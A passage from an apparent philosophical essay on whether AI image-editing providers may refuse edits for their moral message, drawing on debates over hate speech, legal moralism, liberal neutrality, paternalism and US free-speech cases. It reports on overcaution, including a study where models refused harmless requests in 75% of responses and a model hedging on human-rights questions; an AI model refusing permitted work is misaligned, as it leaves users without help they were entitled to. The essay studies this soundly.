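In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, Ronald Dworkin says the argument rests on the principle that citizens acting as individuals owe each other equal concern and respect. He rejects this principle, though he thinks government owes equal concern and respect to every citizen. Government, he argues, may not enforce an official view of human dignity against people who disagree. If it silences racists, it loses some of its right to impose on them the laws they were not free to oppose. Dworkin, an atheist, is deeply offended when people call atheists untrustworthy, because it denies that he is a moral agent, but he accepts their right to hold him in contempt.

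This objection is powerful against a statute but has little force against a company's policy, because a provider passes no laws and has no democratic legitimacy to lose. If private people may use their own resources without showing everyone equal concern, a provider may presumably refuse to draw apes for a racist.

Another of Dworkin's points does apply to AI providers. He notes that Waldron seems to defend only bans on the crudest speech, the kind that compares people to rats or cockroaches, and he doubts that anybody seeking wide support would talk like that. They would instead say that immigrants "should all be sent back where they came from", which doesn't deny that immigrants are human and is also a position on immigration policy. A provider likewise has to choose between a narrow rule that stops the ape poster but misses most of the propaganda that works, and a broad rule that requires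 the company to take sides on immigration.

Nadine Strossen, a law professor and former president of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objects on practical grounds. In *HATE* (2018) she argued that hate speech laws are too vague to enforce fairly, that officials have often used them against minorities and dissenters, and that answering hateful speech works better than suppressing it. Automated filters make the problem of vague rules worse, as when the Photoshop user's prompt for a Second World War soldier failed. Image models are also useful for answering hateful speech, provided they will draw the hateful thing being discussed.

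Waldron declines to argue that hate speech laws reduce discrimination or violence. His argument depends on what people can infer from their surroundings, and therefore on whether a picture is published, which a provider usually can't know when a user requests the edit. I think the argument still succeeds for pictures like the ape poster.

 Their purpose is plain from the image alone, and no position in a political debate depends on them.

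### The combined effect of many edits

A million drawings in praise of long skirts might change what people regard as normal, even if one drawing changes nothing. The same could be true of edits that lighten skin or narrow waists. Defenders of a moral-message rule can argue that only the provider can see the whole stream of requests, so only the provider can act on it. Waldron reports that the early Anti-Defamation League similarly feared that signs excluding Jews would become an established feature of the landscape.

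There is some evidence that media can shift norms. Anne Becker and colleagues (2002) surveyed schoolgirls in a Fijian province just after television arrived in 1995 and another group in 1998. The share whose answers indicated disordered eating rose from 12.7% to 29.2%. But each group had only about 65 girls, and the study had no comparison province without television, so other changes in Fiji could explain part of the rise. Shelly Grabe, Monique Ward and Janet Hyde (2008) pooled 77 studies and found small to moderate links between seeing thin models in the media and women's dissatisfaction with their bodies. Christopher Ferguson's larger review (2013) found little effect except on women who were already dissatisfied.

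Elizabeth Levy Paluck's experiment in Rwanda (2009) has a stronger design. She randomly assigned communities to hear a radio soap opera about reconciliation or one about health. After a year, the reconciliation soap opera had changed listeners' perceptions of what other people considered normal, but had hardly changed their personal beliefs. This fits the accumulation argument quite well, because a norm of dress consists largely of what people think others expect.

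None of these studies examined edited photographs, and all concern professional programmes or images with large audiences. Most user edits reach a handful of people. DignifAI's images reached millions through a few prominent accounts, which suggests that distribution mattered more than the number of pictures. The evidence makes it plausible that a large number of edits could change a norm, but gives little reason to think that refusing them one at a time would prevent this.

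The effects of refusals also accumulate. A large provider that declines every picture praising modest dress applies a single preference to all its users, which may influence norms more than scattered requests for differing messages. A provider worried about norms has the milder option of varying the clothes, bodies and skin colours the model supplies when a user asks only for "a woman in a garden", while still following specific requests.

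### The Devlin–Hart debate and the offence principle

The remaining argument doesn't depend on an injury. Legal moralism is the view that conduct may be prohibited because it is immoral, even if it harms nobody. As Wall (2023) recounts, the best-known modern debate about it began in Britain in the late 1950s, after an official report recommended more liberal laws on prostitution and "homosexual offences". Patrick Devlin, a judge, opposed the report's reasoning, and H. L. A. Hart, a professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, defended a version of Mill's harm principle.

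Devlin argued that a shared morality holds a society together, much as a recognised government does, and that a society may use the law to protect that morality. He didn't think every immoral act should be a crime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he held that immorality gives lawmakers a provisional reason to act, which they must weigh against privacy, liberty and the side effects of a ban. He therefore thought the law should punish cruelty to animals but tolerate private, consensual gay sex, although he considered both wrong.

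Hart accepted that no society can survive without some shared rules, such as limits on violence and dishonesty, but he denied that a society is identical with its whole morality at a given moment. If it were, any change in a society's morality would end that society and replace it with another. Devlin also cared about how strongly people held a belief, whatever its quality, and by that standard the defenders of apartheid had a moral claim to preserve it.

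A provider could meet Devlin's balancing test more easily than a government, because refusing an edit sends nobody to prison. But the basis of his argument fits a provider much less well, because it assumes one society with a common morality, and a large provider has users in both Riyadh and Stockholm. Devlin also distrusted the moral expertise of educated elites, and wanted lawmakers to find "not the true belief but the common belief". A policy team in California deciding which edits people around the world can make is close to the arrangement he wanted to avoid.

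Later moralists dropped the appeal to common belief. Michael Moore holds that some acts are wrong whatever a society thinks of them, and that harm matters because causing it breaches a moral obligation. A provider could follow Moore and refuse the two-panel drawing because its message is false and demeaning. The provider would then have to be right about modesty and have some way to persuade users who disagree.

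Joel Feinberg's offence principle might justify keeping gruesome pictures off a public feed, but it does not support a rule against moral outlooks. Under this principle, preventing serious offence to others is a good reason for a criminal ban, if the ban is probably necessary and effective. Feinberg weighed how intense and lasting the offence is, and how easily people can avoid it, against the value of the conduct to the person engaged in it and to society. By these standards the case for refusing the drawing is weak, since the provider delivers it only to the user who asked for it. Feinberg also held that the offensiveness of an opinion could never be enough to justify suppressing it, although an offensive manner of expressing it sometimes could.

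### A sexual drawing of an invented minor

Legal moralism's best example is a request to sexualize a drawing of an invented child. Almost everyone wants providers to refuse this edit, but a harm-only rule allows it because it involves no real child.

American constitutional law has protected some pictures of this kind. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended a federal ban on sexual images of real children to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated images and films with young-looking adults. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government may ban obscene works, which appeal to prurient interest, are patently offensive by community standards and lack serious value. It may also ban sexual pictures of real children even if they aren't obscene, because making them involves abuse and circulating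 them prolongs the injury. The extension covered pictures that were neither obscene nor of real children. Justice Kennedy's examples in the majority opinion included film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

The government offered several other reasons, and the majority rejected each of them:

- **Abusers might use the pictures to seduce children.** Kennedy answered that they could also use cartoons and candy, and that the state can't ban material for adults merely to keep it from children.
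- **The pictures might encourage abuse.** The majority found the causal link "contingent and indirect", and required a direct connection to imminent crime.
- **Virtual pictures might sustain the market for real ones.** The majority thought it likelier that they would replace them, since few pornographers would risk prosecution if invented images sufficed.
- **Prosecutors might be unable to tell the two apart.** The majority replied that the state may not ban protected speech in order to catch unprotected speech.

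The ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* notes that the challengers did not contest the Act's ban on altering pictures of identifiable children into sexual ones. The distinction between that ban and the provisions the Court struck down is nearly the one a harm-only rule makes.

The Seventh Circuit applied the ruling to AI-generated images in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a software engineer used Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of invented children and sent some to a minor. In August the court upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing obscene images, because Supreme Court precedents protect private possession at home. He still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. The judges had "some concerns" about where the precedents set the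 limits of this protection but said they weren't free to change them. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

Providers refuse to produce child sexual abuse material regardless of how these cases are decided. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) bans it whether or not it is AI-generated, and also prohibits fictional stories that sexualise minors. Anthropic's ban, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, extends to role-play. Even the maker of Grok, which Bloomberg Law describes as positioning itself as less restrained than its competitors, had such a rule by January 2026.

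The companies mostly present this as preventing harm. Google lists child sexual abuse content under dangerous or illegal activities, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's firmest limits in terms of "critical and high severity harms". Risk explains the refusal of the drawing better than harm does. The provider can't verify that the child is invented, and a user could trace a photograph. Obscene drawings can lead to prosecution. OpenAI has also seen users upload real abuse material as part of a fictional role-play, so an exception for fiction would be easy to exploit. A company can reasonably act on dangers that the Supreme Court found too speculative, because wrongly refusing an artist one picture is far less serious than wrongly convicting someone, who could spend years in prison.

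Risk doesn't fully explain this refusal, though. Even if a provider could prove that the child was invented, that the drawing was legal and that nobody but the user would ever see it, it is hard to believe that any mainstream provider would agree to make it. The remaining reason is a moral judgement that people shouldn't treat children, even imaginary ones, as sexual objects. A provider that otherwise follows a harm-only rule should admit that this is an exception and explain why.

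A rule can have a moral basis without favouring one viewpoint over another. A provider can refuse to edit a sexual drawing of a child because of what it depicts, whatever opinion the user means to express, even if the user made it to condemn abuse. This exception therefore doesn't establish that providers may refuse edits for their moral message. Refusing to edit an essay on the age of consent would be different, because the provider would be judging an argument.

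### DignifAI's message and its opposite

DignifAI's critics say its message is a judgement on women. UltraViolet called it an attempt to "shame us and police our bodies". The two-panel drawing expresses the same message without targeting a real woman. The opposite edit would start with a drawing of a woman in a headscarf and a long dress, and add a panel where she wears a short dress and holds a drink. The caption would again ask which version of her deserves respect.

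The complicity argument applies equally to both drawings, because the model composes both. The group harm argument also applies to both, because each caption implies that some women have forfeited equal respect, though the second may do more damage where the headscarf marks its wearer as a member of a vulnerable minority. If the captions merely recommended long or short skirts, Waldron's argument wouldn't apply to either, since he protects people's standing but leaves their convictions open to attack. The argument still holds after the swap, but the rule it supports is about the denial of equal standing, not dress. That rule still depends on viewpoint, because it would allow a caption saying that both women deserve respect.

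The accumulation argument can support opposite conclusions in different places. Pictures edited to cover women more, like DignifAI's, go against the prevailing norm where most advertising shows bare skin, while pictures edited to cover women less go against it where the authorities punish women for showing their hair. The provider has to decide which norm it wants to protect before it can call either trend harmful. Devlin's moralism also gives opposite answers in different countries.

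Only a moralism like Moore's can justify condemning one drawing everywhere while allowing the other. A provider that wants to refuse edits that express DignifAI's outlook and permit edits that express the opposite therefore has to say that one view of modesty is correct, because it can't rely on complicity, group harm or cumulative effects.

### Whose morality the rule enforces

The obvious objection is that whoever applies such a rule will enforce their own morality. A new policy team or owner could use the same clause, unchanged, to refuse the opposite drawing. Models may also enforce the morality of people outside the company, by refusing to help users get round bad rules those people wrote. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models from seven families would help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined in 75% of responses, even though the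 requests involved nothing dangerous, and some declined after discussing why the rule lacked force.

Defenders of the moral-message rule reply that every rule involves moral judgements. The harm-only rule involves them because Feinberg gave up on a purely factual concept of harm and counted only setbacks that result from "morally indefensible conduct". A lawful-use rule relies on the legislature's moral judgements. The defenders argue that if a provider can't avoid such judgements, it should at least make good ones openly.

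The reply shows that even a harm-only rule rests on moral judgements, but some moral judgements divide users far more than others. A woman who covers her hair and a woman who doesn't can both accept a rule against humiliating either of them, while a rule about which of them is properly dressed would favour one of them.

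## Pluralism and paternalism

A provider that gives one of those women the picture she wants and refuses the other takes a position on how people should live. Political philosophers have argued for half a century about whether a government may take such positions. Many defend liberal neutrality, the view that a state should not use its power to favour one conception of the good life over another. Such a conception might centre on a religious faith, a devotion to art or a quiet family life. A company isn't a state, so a provider needs to check that these arguments apply to it before relying on them.

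### The case for a neutral state

John Rawls started from the fact that people who think carefully and in good faith still disagree about religion and ethics. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he attributed this to the "burdens of judgment": the evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, and they bring different experiences to it. He saw such disagreement as the normal result of free institutions, and concluded that a state should justify its basic laws with reasons that citizens of different faiths could all accept.

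Ronald Dworkin, who opposed Waldron on hate speech, derived neutrality from the equal concern and respect that a government owes its citizens. He later defended a right to "ethical independence". He wrote that we can't escape the influence of other people's ideas about how to live, but that the environment these ideas create should be shaped "organically by the decisions of millions of people", not imposed by majorities through politics (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, 2007).

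Charles Larmore argues that people are distinctive in being able to think and act on reasons, so anyone who forces a principle on them must be able to justify it to them as well as to himself. Mill had earlier argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong. His argument applies even when everyone agrees, because a whole society could agree about modest dress and still be mistaken.

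Defenders of neutrality also disagree about what it forbids. Under a popular version, the state may not justify its actions by appealing to a contested ideal. This leaves a loophole, because a government could still promote one religion by arguing that a shared faith keeps the peace. Some philosophers therefore add that the state may not pursue a neutral goal by favouring one ideal. A provider that refused to make pictures praising modesty only to avoid bad publicity would be using the same loophole.

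### Raz's objection and Quong's defence

Joseph Raz thought the liberal state should not be neutral. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that the state should promote good lives. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that a good modern life requires autonomy, which means shaping one's own life through free choices. But he thought autonomy was valuable only when people used it to pursue something worthwhile, so the state should make sure they have enough good options. It may subsidise valuable activities and discourage worthless ones, but it should use coercion only to prevent harm.

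Raz also believed that many incompatible ways of life are good. Wall has developed this into a restricted form of neutrality, in which the state stays neutral only between ideals that reason can't rank. A provider that adopted it could treat pictures praising long skirts the same as pictures praising short skirts, and still refuse to glorify starvation. But it would be difficult to decide which ideals reason can't rank.

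Perfectionists also answer the argument from respect, arguing that because people can change their minds, a state can respect a citizen's ability to reason without respecting every view she holds. Martha Nussbaum replies that some beliefs are so central to people's search for meaning that a government which disparages them treats the believers as less worthy.

Jonathan Quong defends neutrality in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). He tells Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that Raz faces a dilemma. If autonomy has value only when people choose well, Raz has too little reason to object to painless ways of stopping bad choices, such as a government hypnotising citizens so that they never think of watching a Michael Bay film. If Raz rejects that because it undermines people's independence, he should also reject many subsidies. Quong considers these subsidies manipulative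 because the government takes money people could have spent as they liked and uses it to steer them towards what it approves of.

Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, points out that this assumes people had a right to all of that money. Raz thinks citizens owe each other the conditions for autonomy, including a range of good options, so the tax may only collect what they owe.

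Quong also has to explain why a state may take sides on justice, since people disagree about that just as much. He replies that reasonable people who disagree about justice share a standard, because they all accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. An atheist and a devout Catholic arguing about sex before marriage may share no such standard. Quong therefore denies that neo-Nazis have a protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing.

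Applied to the two-panel drawing, Quong's view, like Waldron's argument, distinguishes denying a woman equal standing from merely recommending long skirts. But Billingham objects that perfectionists could write their own values into the definition of a reasonable person, and that Quong hasn't shown why his definition is better. A provider that followed Quong would therefore have to defend equality as a value it has chosen.

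### From states to companies

Some of these arguments depend on coercion. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* examines Gerald Gaus's argument that coercion always needs moral justification and that political power is unavoidably coercive. Refusing to lengthen a skirt in a picture coerces nobody, so Gaus's argument doesn't apply to providers, and Larmore's applies only weakly. Dworkin's argument from equal concern doesn't directly apply either, because he denied that private citizens owe each other equal concern.

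Private institutions, like governments, are fallible and face reasonable disagreement. The editor of a Catholic magazine can be wrong, but nobody expects the magazine to be neutral about Catholicism. Anyone who argues that providers should be neutral therefore has to identify what makes them more like a government than like the magazine. The best candidate is power, which depends on a provider's market share, the scale at which it applies its rules, and how easily users can leave.

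Dworkin's worry about the ethical environment applies more strongly to large providers, because a large provider's policy replaces many separate decisions with one. Users can usually switch apps far more easily than citizens can emigrate, which weakens the case for neutrality. But switching is harder for a firm that has built its product on one provider's model, and it achieves little if every large provider refuses the same edits. A dominant company with a general-purpose model therefore has a strong moral reason to be neutral, while a small company that makes a design tool for churches has hardly any.

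*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further and describes private control of AI as "de facto public authority". When companies make rules about speech and opportunity, people judge them by public standards and notice that no political community wrote the rules. The paper argues that better internal procedures can't fix this and recommends binding public law and ways for affected people to contest the rules. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's norms to AI that shapes a society's main institutions and concludes that such systems must meet a standard of public justification. This argument applies better to a model that helps allocate welfare benefits than to one that retouches holiday photographs.

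Training a model on human opinion doesn't provide the missing authority. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on using crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and written "constitutions" to give models values. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the model's answer is right, and none makes that answer politically legitimate. Their argument favours providers staying out of such disputes.

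Raz's own theory of authority makes it difficult for a company to adopt his perfectionism and promote good lives. Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the second would follow the reasons that apply to her better by obeying than by deciding for herself. A provider would therefore have to know more than its users do about how they should dress. Even that might not be enough. In Quong's example, an aunt may be right that her nephew should learn chess instead of watching sitcom reruns, but this gives her no authority over how he spends his evenings. Refusals are also a poor way to pursue Raz's goal of a wide range of good options, since each refusal removes an option without adding one.

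### When a refusal is paternalistic

Users may object to a refusal on more personal grounds. Suppose a man asks to see himself thinner and the provider declines because it worries about his body image. He might reasonably complain that the company is treating him like a child. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin, a different philosopher from Ronald, sets three conditions for this charge. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if:

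- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does this without Y's consent;
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

The refusal to show the man thinner clearly meets the last two conditions. It is less clear that the refusal counts as interference, because the company is declining to help him rather than stopping him. Dworkin discusses a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it's doubtful whether the father interfered with anyone's liberty. A user with a free account is much like that child, but a subscriber who paid for an editing tool has a stronger complaint.

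Other definitions of paternalism make the charge easier to prove. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty. For Quong, people act paternalistically, even without interfering, when they try to benefit someone partly because they doubt that person's ability to decide well. His definition explains why the refusal is insulting even though the man can use another app. Quong considers it presumptively wrong to treat competent adults this way, but thinks strong enough reasons can justify it. The presumption doesn't cover young children, so stricter limits for them need less justification.

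The charge of paternalism fails when the photograph shows a stranger, because a provider that refuses to undress her is protecting her from the user, not the user from himself. The refusal can be paternalistic if she agrees to the edit. Suppose a woman asks a friend to edit a photo of her to put her in a bikini as a joke, and the provider refuses the friend in order to protect her. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, because the refusal restricts somebody besides the person it is meant to benefit.

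A refusal based on the message is different again. Dworkin's example is dwarf tossing, a bar-room contest in which people throw paid volunteers in protective gear. A legislature might ban this to protect the volunteers, which would be paternalism, or because it considers the activity wrong in itself, which would be legal moralism. Dworkin also recognises moral paternalism, which aims to protect people's character. The table sorts the eight test edits by the reasons a provider might give for refusing them.

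| Edit | To protect someone else | For the user's own good (paternalism) | Because the content is wrong (moralism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a stranger | It would expose her | None | Nudity is indecent |
| Adding clothes to a stranger | People would use it to harass her | None | Its view of women is wrong |
| Removing one's own tattoos | None | He may feel worse about his body | Nobody should be ashamed of tattoos |
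| Changing apparent race or weight | It would humiliate a classmate | The user may feel worse about himself | Such changes are demeaning |
| Satirising a head of state | Voters might believe it | None | Leaders deserve respect |
| Adding a hate symbol | The taunt would frighten the classmate | None | Nobody should reproduce the symbol |
| Sexualising an invented minor | The user may have traced a real child | It may corrupt the user | Nobody should sexualise children |
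| Reversing an essay's moral view | None | He may talk himself into a bad opinion | The opposite view is wrong |

A provider can refuse the same edit for different reasons, and a user can't tell whether the refusal is paternalistic without knowing which reason applies. A provider that declines to remove a man's tattoos from a photo has no protective reason. If it refuses to rewrite an essay about eating meat, it must be judging either the user or the argument.

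A provider concerned about a user can warn him instead of refusing the edit. Soft paternalists interfere only to find out whether people know what they are doing and are acting freely. In Mill's example, you may stop a man from stepping onto a broken bridge if you can't warn him, but once he understands the danger, soft paternalists let him cross. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) recommends something similar for systems that handle data from people's brains. The AI would warn of a risk or suggest a less invasive option, then proceed if the user shows that he understands. An editing tool could tell the man who asked to look thinner that the result isn't a realistic goal, and then make the edit. A warning wouldn't protect a stranger in the photograph, because she wouldn't see it.

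### Fisher and colleagues on the impossibility of neutrality

Even a provider that accepts all this may doubt that neutrality is achievable. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that it isn't. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and write mainly about language models' answers.

Part of their argument is philosophical. Neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. There is no neutral point between left and right, since moderation is also a political position. Declining to act isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

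The remaining reasons are technical. Models learn from texts and from human ratings of their answers, both of which contain biases. Their answers are also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased answer.

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality. They cite Raz, who opposed making neutrality a principle for the state but conceded that it "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight approaches, some for a single output, some for a whole system, and one for the "ecosystem" of all the AI models in use. They assess each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning people's control over what they get.

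| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | Giving no answer | Usefulness, user agency |
| Output | Avoidance | Giving related information but no direct answer | Clarity, user agency |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
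| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating users and comparable topics consistently | User agency |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the model's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different biases | Safety, clarity |

The researchers based these ratings on reasoning rather than measurements. Some are debatable. For example, they count a refusal as safe, although they also warn that it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

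The paper also tests which output-level techniques models used in practice. The researchers thought a model should answer questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly, without balancing opposing views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Whether this was too cautious depends on whether human rights are open to reasonable disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of the desired response was subjective, and any test of neutrality requires such a choice.

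### Degrees of neutrality

One rule can be more neutral than another even if no rule is perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues accept this, but they don't explain how to rank two rules. One way is to apply both rules to the same matched pairs. One rule is more neutral on those pairs if it treats both sides alike in every pair where the other does, and in at least one more.

A consent rule that exempts holders of public office treats both sides alike in three of the earlier pairs: lengthening or shortening a stranger's skirt, showing the president as a hero or with a clown's nose, and placing the sisters at a stove or a boardroom table. The rule against promoting traditional gender roles treats the two edits of the sisters differently, so the consent rule is more neutral across these three pairs.

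Without the exemption, a president could veto only the clown, so the consent rule would in practice be less even-handed than its rival on that pair but more even-handed on the others. Rules can't always be ranked by how neutral they are, and choosing between these two would require a judgment about which disputes matter most.

The philosophical objections are also weaker for edits than for a model's own answers. A provider that makes both sisters' pictures hasn't taken a moderate position between them, and it hasn't stayed inactive. Testers can compare how it treats the two requests without judging anyone's intentions or predicting the effect on society. The provider still affirms tolerance, which people who want it to suppress the other side will not consider neutral, but tolerance is a much smaller commitment than a view about how women should dress. Fisher and colleagues themselves mention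 that a more limited neutrality, in the reasons given for a principle, may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

### Refusing both sides

Three of Fisher and colleagues' eight approximations have obvious uses in editing. One is refusal. A provider could refuse every edit to clothing, whether the user wants more or less of it. If the rule applies to everyone, it passes the matched-pair test. Refusing only requests for more clothing, or only requests for less, would make the whole system biased, even if each refusal looked neutral on its own.

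A ban on all clothing edits affects the woman who wants a headscarf in her own photograph, the woman who wants a bikini in hers, and the photographer who only needs to replace an old tank top. It doesn't always affect people equally, because those who are happy with how most pictures already look need fewer edits than those who want to change the prevailing style.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality in a way that accounts for this drawback. Suppose two groups disagree on an issue, and let s₁ and s₂ be their approval of a model's response. The definition first excludes every response for which some alternative would please one group more without pleasing the other less. The remaining responses form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral response is the one among them with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Treating the sides equally is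 therefore not enough. If, to take invented figures, each group gives a refusal 0.2 and a helpful response 0.7, both responses have a gap of zero, but the refusal is excluded because both groups prefer the helpful response.

Their results suggest that equal treatment needn't be unpopular. In a survey of 7,434 Americans covering 20 divisive issues, a response with a short paragraph for each side most often met their definition. The two sides' average approval of it differed by less than 5%, and people's approval of it was less than 10% below their approval of a response that took their own side. But the participants judged answers to political questions, so the result may not hold for users who ask for an essay arguing one side.

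### Letting users choose

Under reflective neutrality, each user gets a model that shares their outlook. An editing tool could offer settings for how much skin its pictures show by default, or how freely it uses religious symbols. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) connects this approach with research on pluralistic alignment, which lets different groups set their own targets for a model instead of merging their preferences into one. That research distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism lets people direct the model towards particular values, as these settings would. Distributional pluralism matches the spread of opinion in a population.

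*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns against confusing pluralism with agreement. Drawing on Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and Rawls, it argues that a model shouldn't hide a real conflict of values by echoing the user. This is a serious objection to an adviser that tells people what they already think. The objection matters less for edits, since a user who asks for an essay against his own opinion isn't looking for agreement.

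The more serious problem is that the user's settings don't reflect the wishes of the person in the photograph. A man who switches to "permissive" hasn't obtained a stranger's consent to be shown in a bikini. Providers can therefore let users choose the style and outlook of their edits, but not whether those edits may harm other people.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also want limits on what users can choose. They think pluralism is dangerous as the main goal of alignment because some values produce failing societies. They would require every model to be competent, factually accurate, honest and lawful, and allow variety beyond those requirements. The Grok case showed that, for image editing, requiring lawfulness is not enough without a separate rule about harm to identifiable people.

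### Diversity among providers

The market as a whole could also be neutral, even if individual companies are not. One company might favour modest dress and another sexual freedom, and users could choose between them. Fisher and colleagues express this as Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k, meaning that the available models' responses to the same request must vary by more than a threshold k. They base this on the "marketplace of ideas", which they trace to a 1919 opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Users can choose this way only if they know what each provider favours, so Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would display a model's leanings and their likely sources.

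Diversity may be less useful than it sounds. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the fear that some applicants will be rejected everywhere if every employer uses the same hiring algorithm. They answer that the number of jobs doesn't change, so the same number of applicants end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. Diversity would get more applicants hired only if each employer hired everyone above a fixed score, which would require extra jobs.

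Edits do resemble that exception, because granting one user's request doesn't prevent a provider from granting another's. If five providers each wrongly refuse a fifth of harmless edits and all use the same filter, a fifth of these edits are unavailable from any of them. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse only one harmless edit in 3,125. But independent mistakes also make harmful edits easier to obtain. If five independent providers each stop 95% of attempts to undress a stranger, a user who tries them all has about a 23% chance of succeeding. This is a strong reason for providers to differ on which messages they allow while enforcing the same minimum protection for the people in photographs.

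Real providers are unlikely to be independent of one another. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that separately trained models often give very similar responses, in pictures as well as text. It adds that whether they agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect if there were no problem, and that this expectation has no objective baseline. Several brands may therefore offer less choice than their number suggests. A shared approach does have an advantage in hiring, where Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination is easier to detect and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

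Stray and colleagues prefer a source of information that everyone trusts to rival sources that serve hostile groups. They accept AI designed for advocacy, as long as all sides still trust some widely used models. Their worry about fragmentation applies more to news than to edits, since people don't need a shared source for pictures of their own clothes. A company with a declared outlook can serve users who share it without much harm to others, provided that people who disagree have a good general-purpose alternative.

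## The provider's right to refuse

A company with a declared outlook can offer users a real alternative only if it is allowed to refuse requests that conflict with that outlook. In the United States, its best legal basis is editorial discretion, the First Amendment right of a publisher or compiler of expression to choose what it carries. The amendment doesn't let a user force a provider to lengthen a skirt in a photograph, but it may let the provider refuse if a legislature orders the edit. That depends partly on whether a picture altered by a model counts as the provider's speech.

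### Publishers, marchers and a web designer

In 1972 Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union, ran for the Florida legislature. The Miami Herald published editorials against him and refused to print his replies, although a Florida law entitled candidates to free space to answer such attacks. Tornillo's side argued that a few owners controlled the news and that ordinary people could not answer back. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the newspaper. It held that the state could not override editors' judgment about what to print. It also expected editors to avoid controversy if criticising a candidate obliged them to print a reply.

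*Hurley* (1995) concerned Boston's St Patrick's Day parade, which a private veterans' council organised. A gay, lesbian and bisexual group wanted to march under its own banner, and the council refused. Massachusetts courts ordered the council to admit the group, citing a state law against discrimination in places open to the public. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed because a parade is a form of expression, and adding the banner would change what the parade expressed. The council had let almost everybody else march and had no clear message of its own, but the Court held that an organiser does not lose the right to exclude by being lenient. The Court also noted that the council did not bar gay people from marching with other groups, so its objection was to the banner's message rather than to the people carrying it.

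That distinction came up again in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a web designer in Colorado, planned to offer wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. She sued before any couple had complained, fearing that the state would use its anti-discrimination law against her. Six justices ruled for her. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on facts that both sides had accepted: Smith would work for gay clients on other projects, and each wedding site would be her own original, customised work. He reached this conclusion even though her words would be combined with the couple's. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, answered that a business may decide what to sell but may not refuse to sell it to a protected group.

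*303 Creative* is the closest of these cases to an edit request, because the designer makes what a customer commissions. It would help a provider that refused the drawing contrasting a tattooed woman with a mother in a long skirt, but not one that refused to brighten wedding photographs because both people in them were men, since the provider brightens other couples' photographs and the edit carries no message. An important difference is that Smith intended to design every site herself, whereas nobody at a large provider looks at most requests.

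Editorial discretion also has limits. Congress required cable companies to reserve channels for local broadcasters. In 1994 the Supreme Court said this clearly interfered with the companies' editorial choices, but in 1997 it upheld the requirement by five votes to four as a way to preserve free local television.

### Hosts who were not speaking

In two other cases, the Supreme Court let government require an owner to accommodate other people's speech. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), high-school students had set up a table in a California shopping centre to collect signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism, and a guard told them to leave. California's highest court held that the state constitution protected the students. The owner argued that having to let them in would violate his own freedom of speech. The US Supreme Court rejected his argument because the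 centre was open to the public, so visitors were unlikely to think that the students spoke for him, because he could put up signs saying that they didn't, and because the state hadn't chosen the message.

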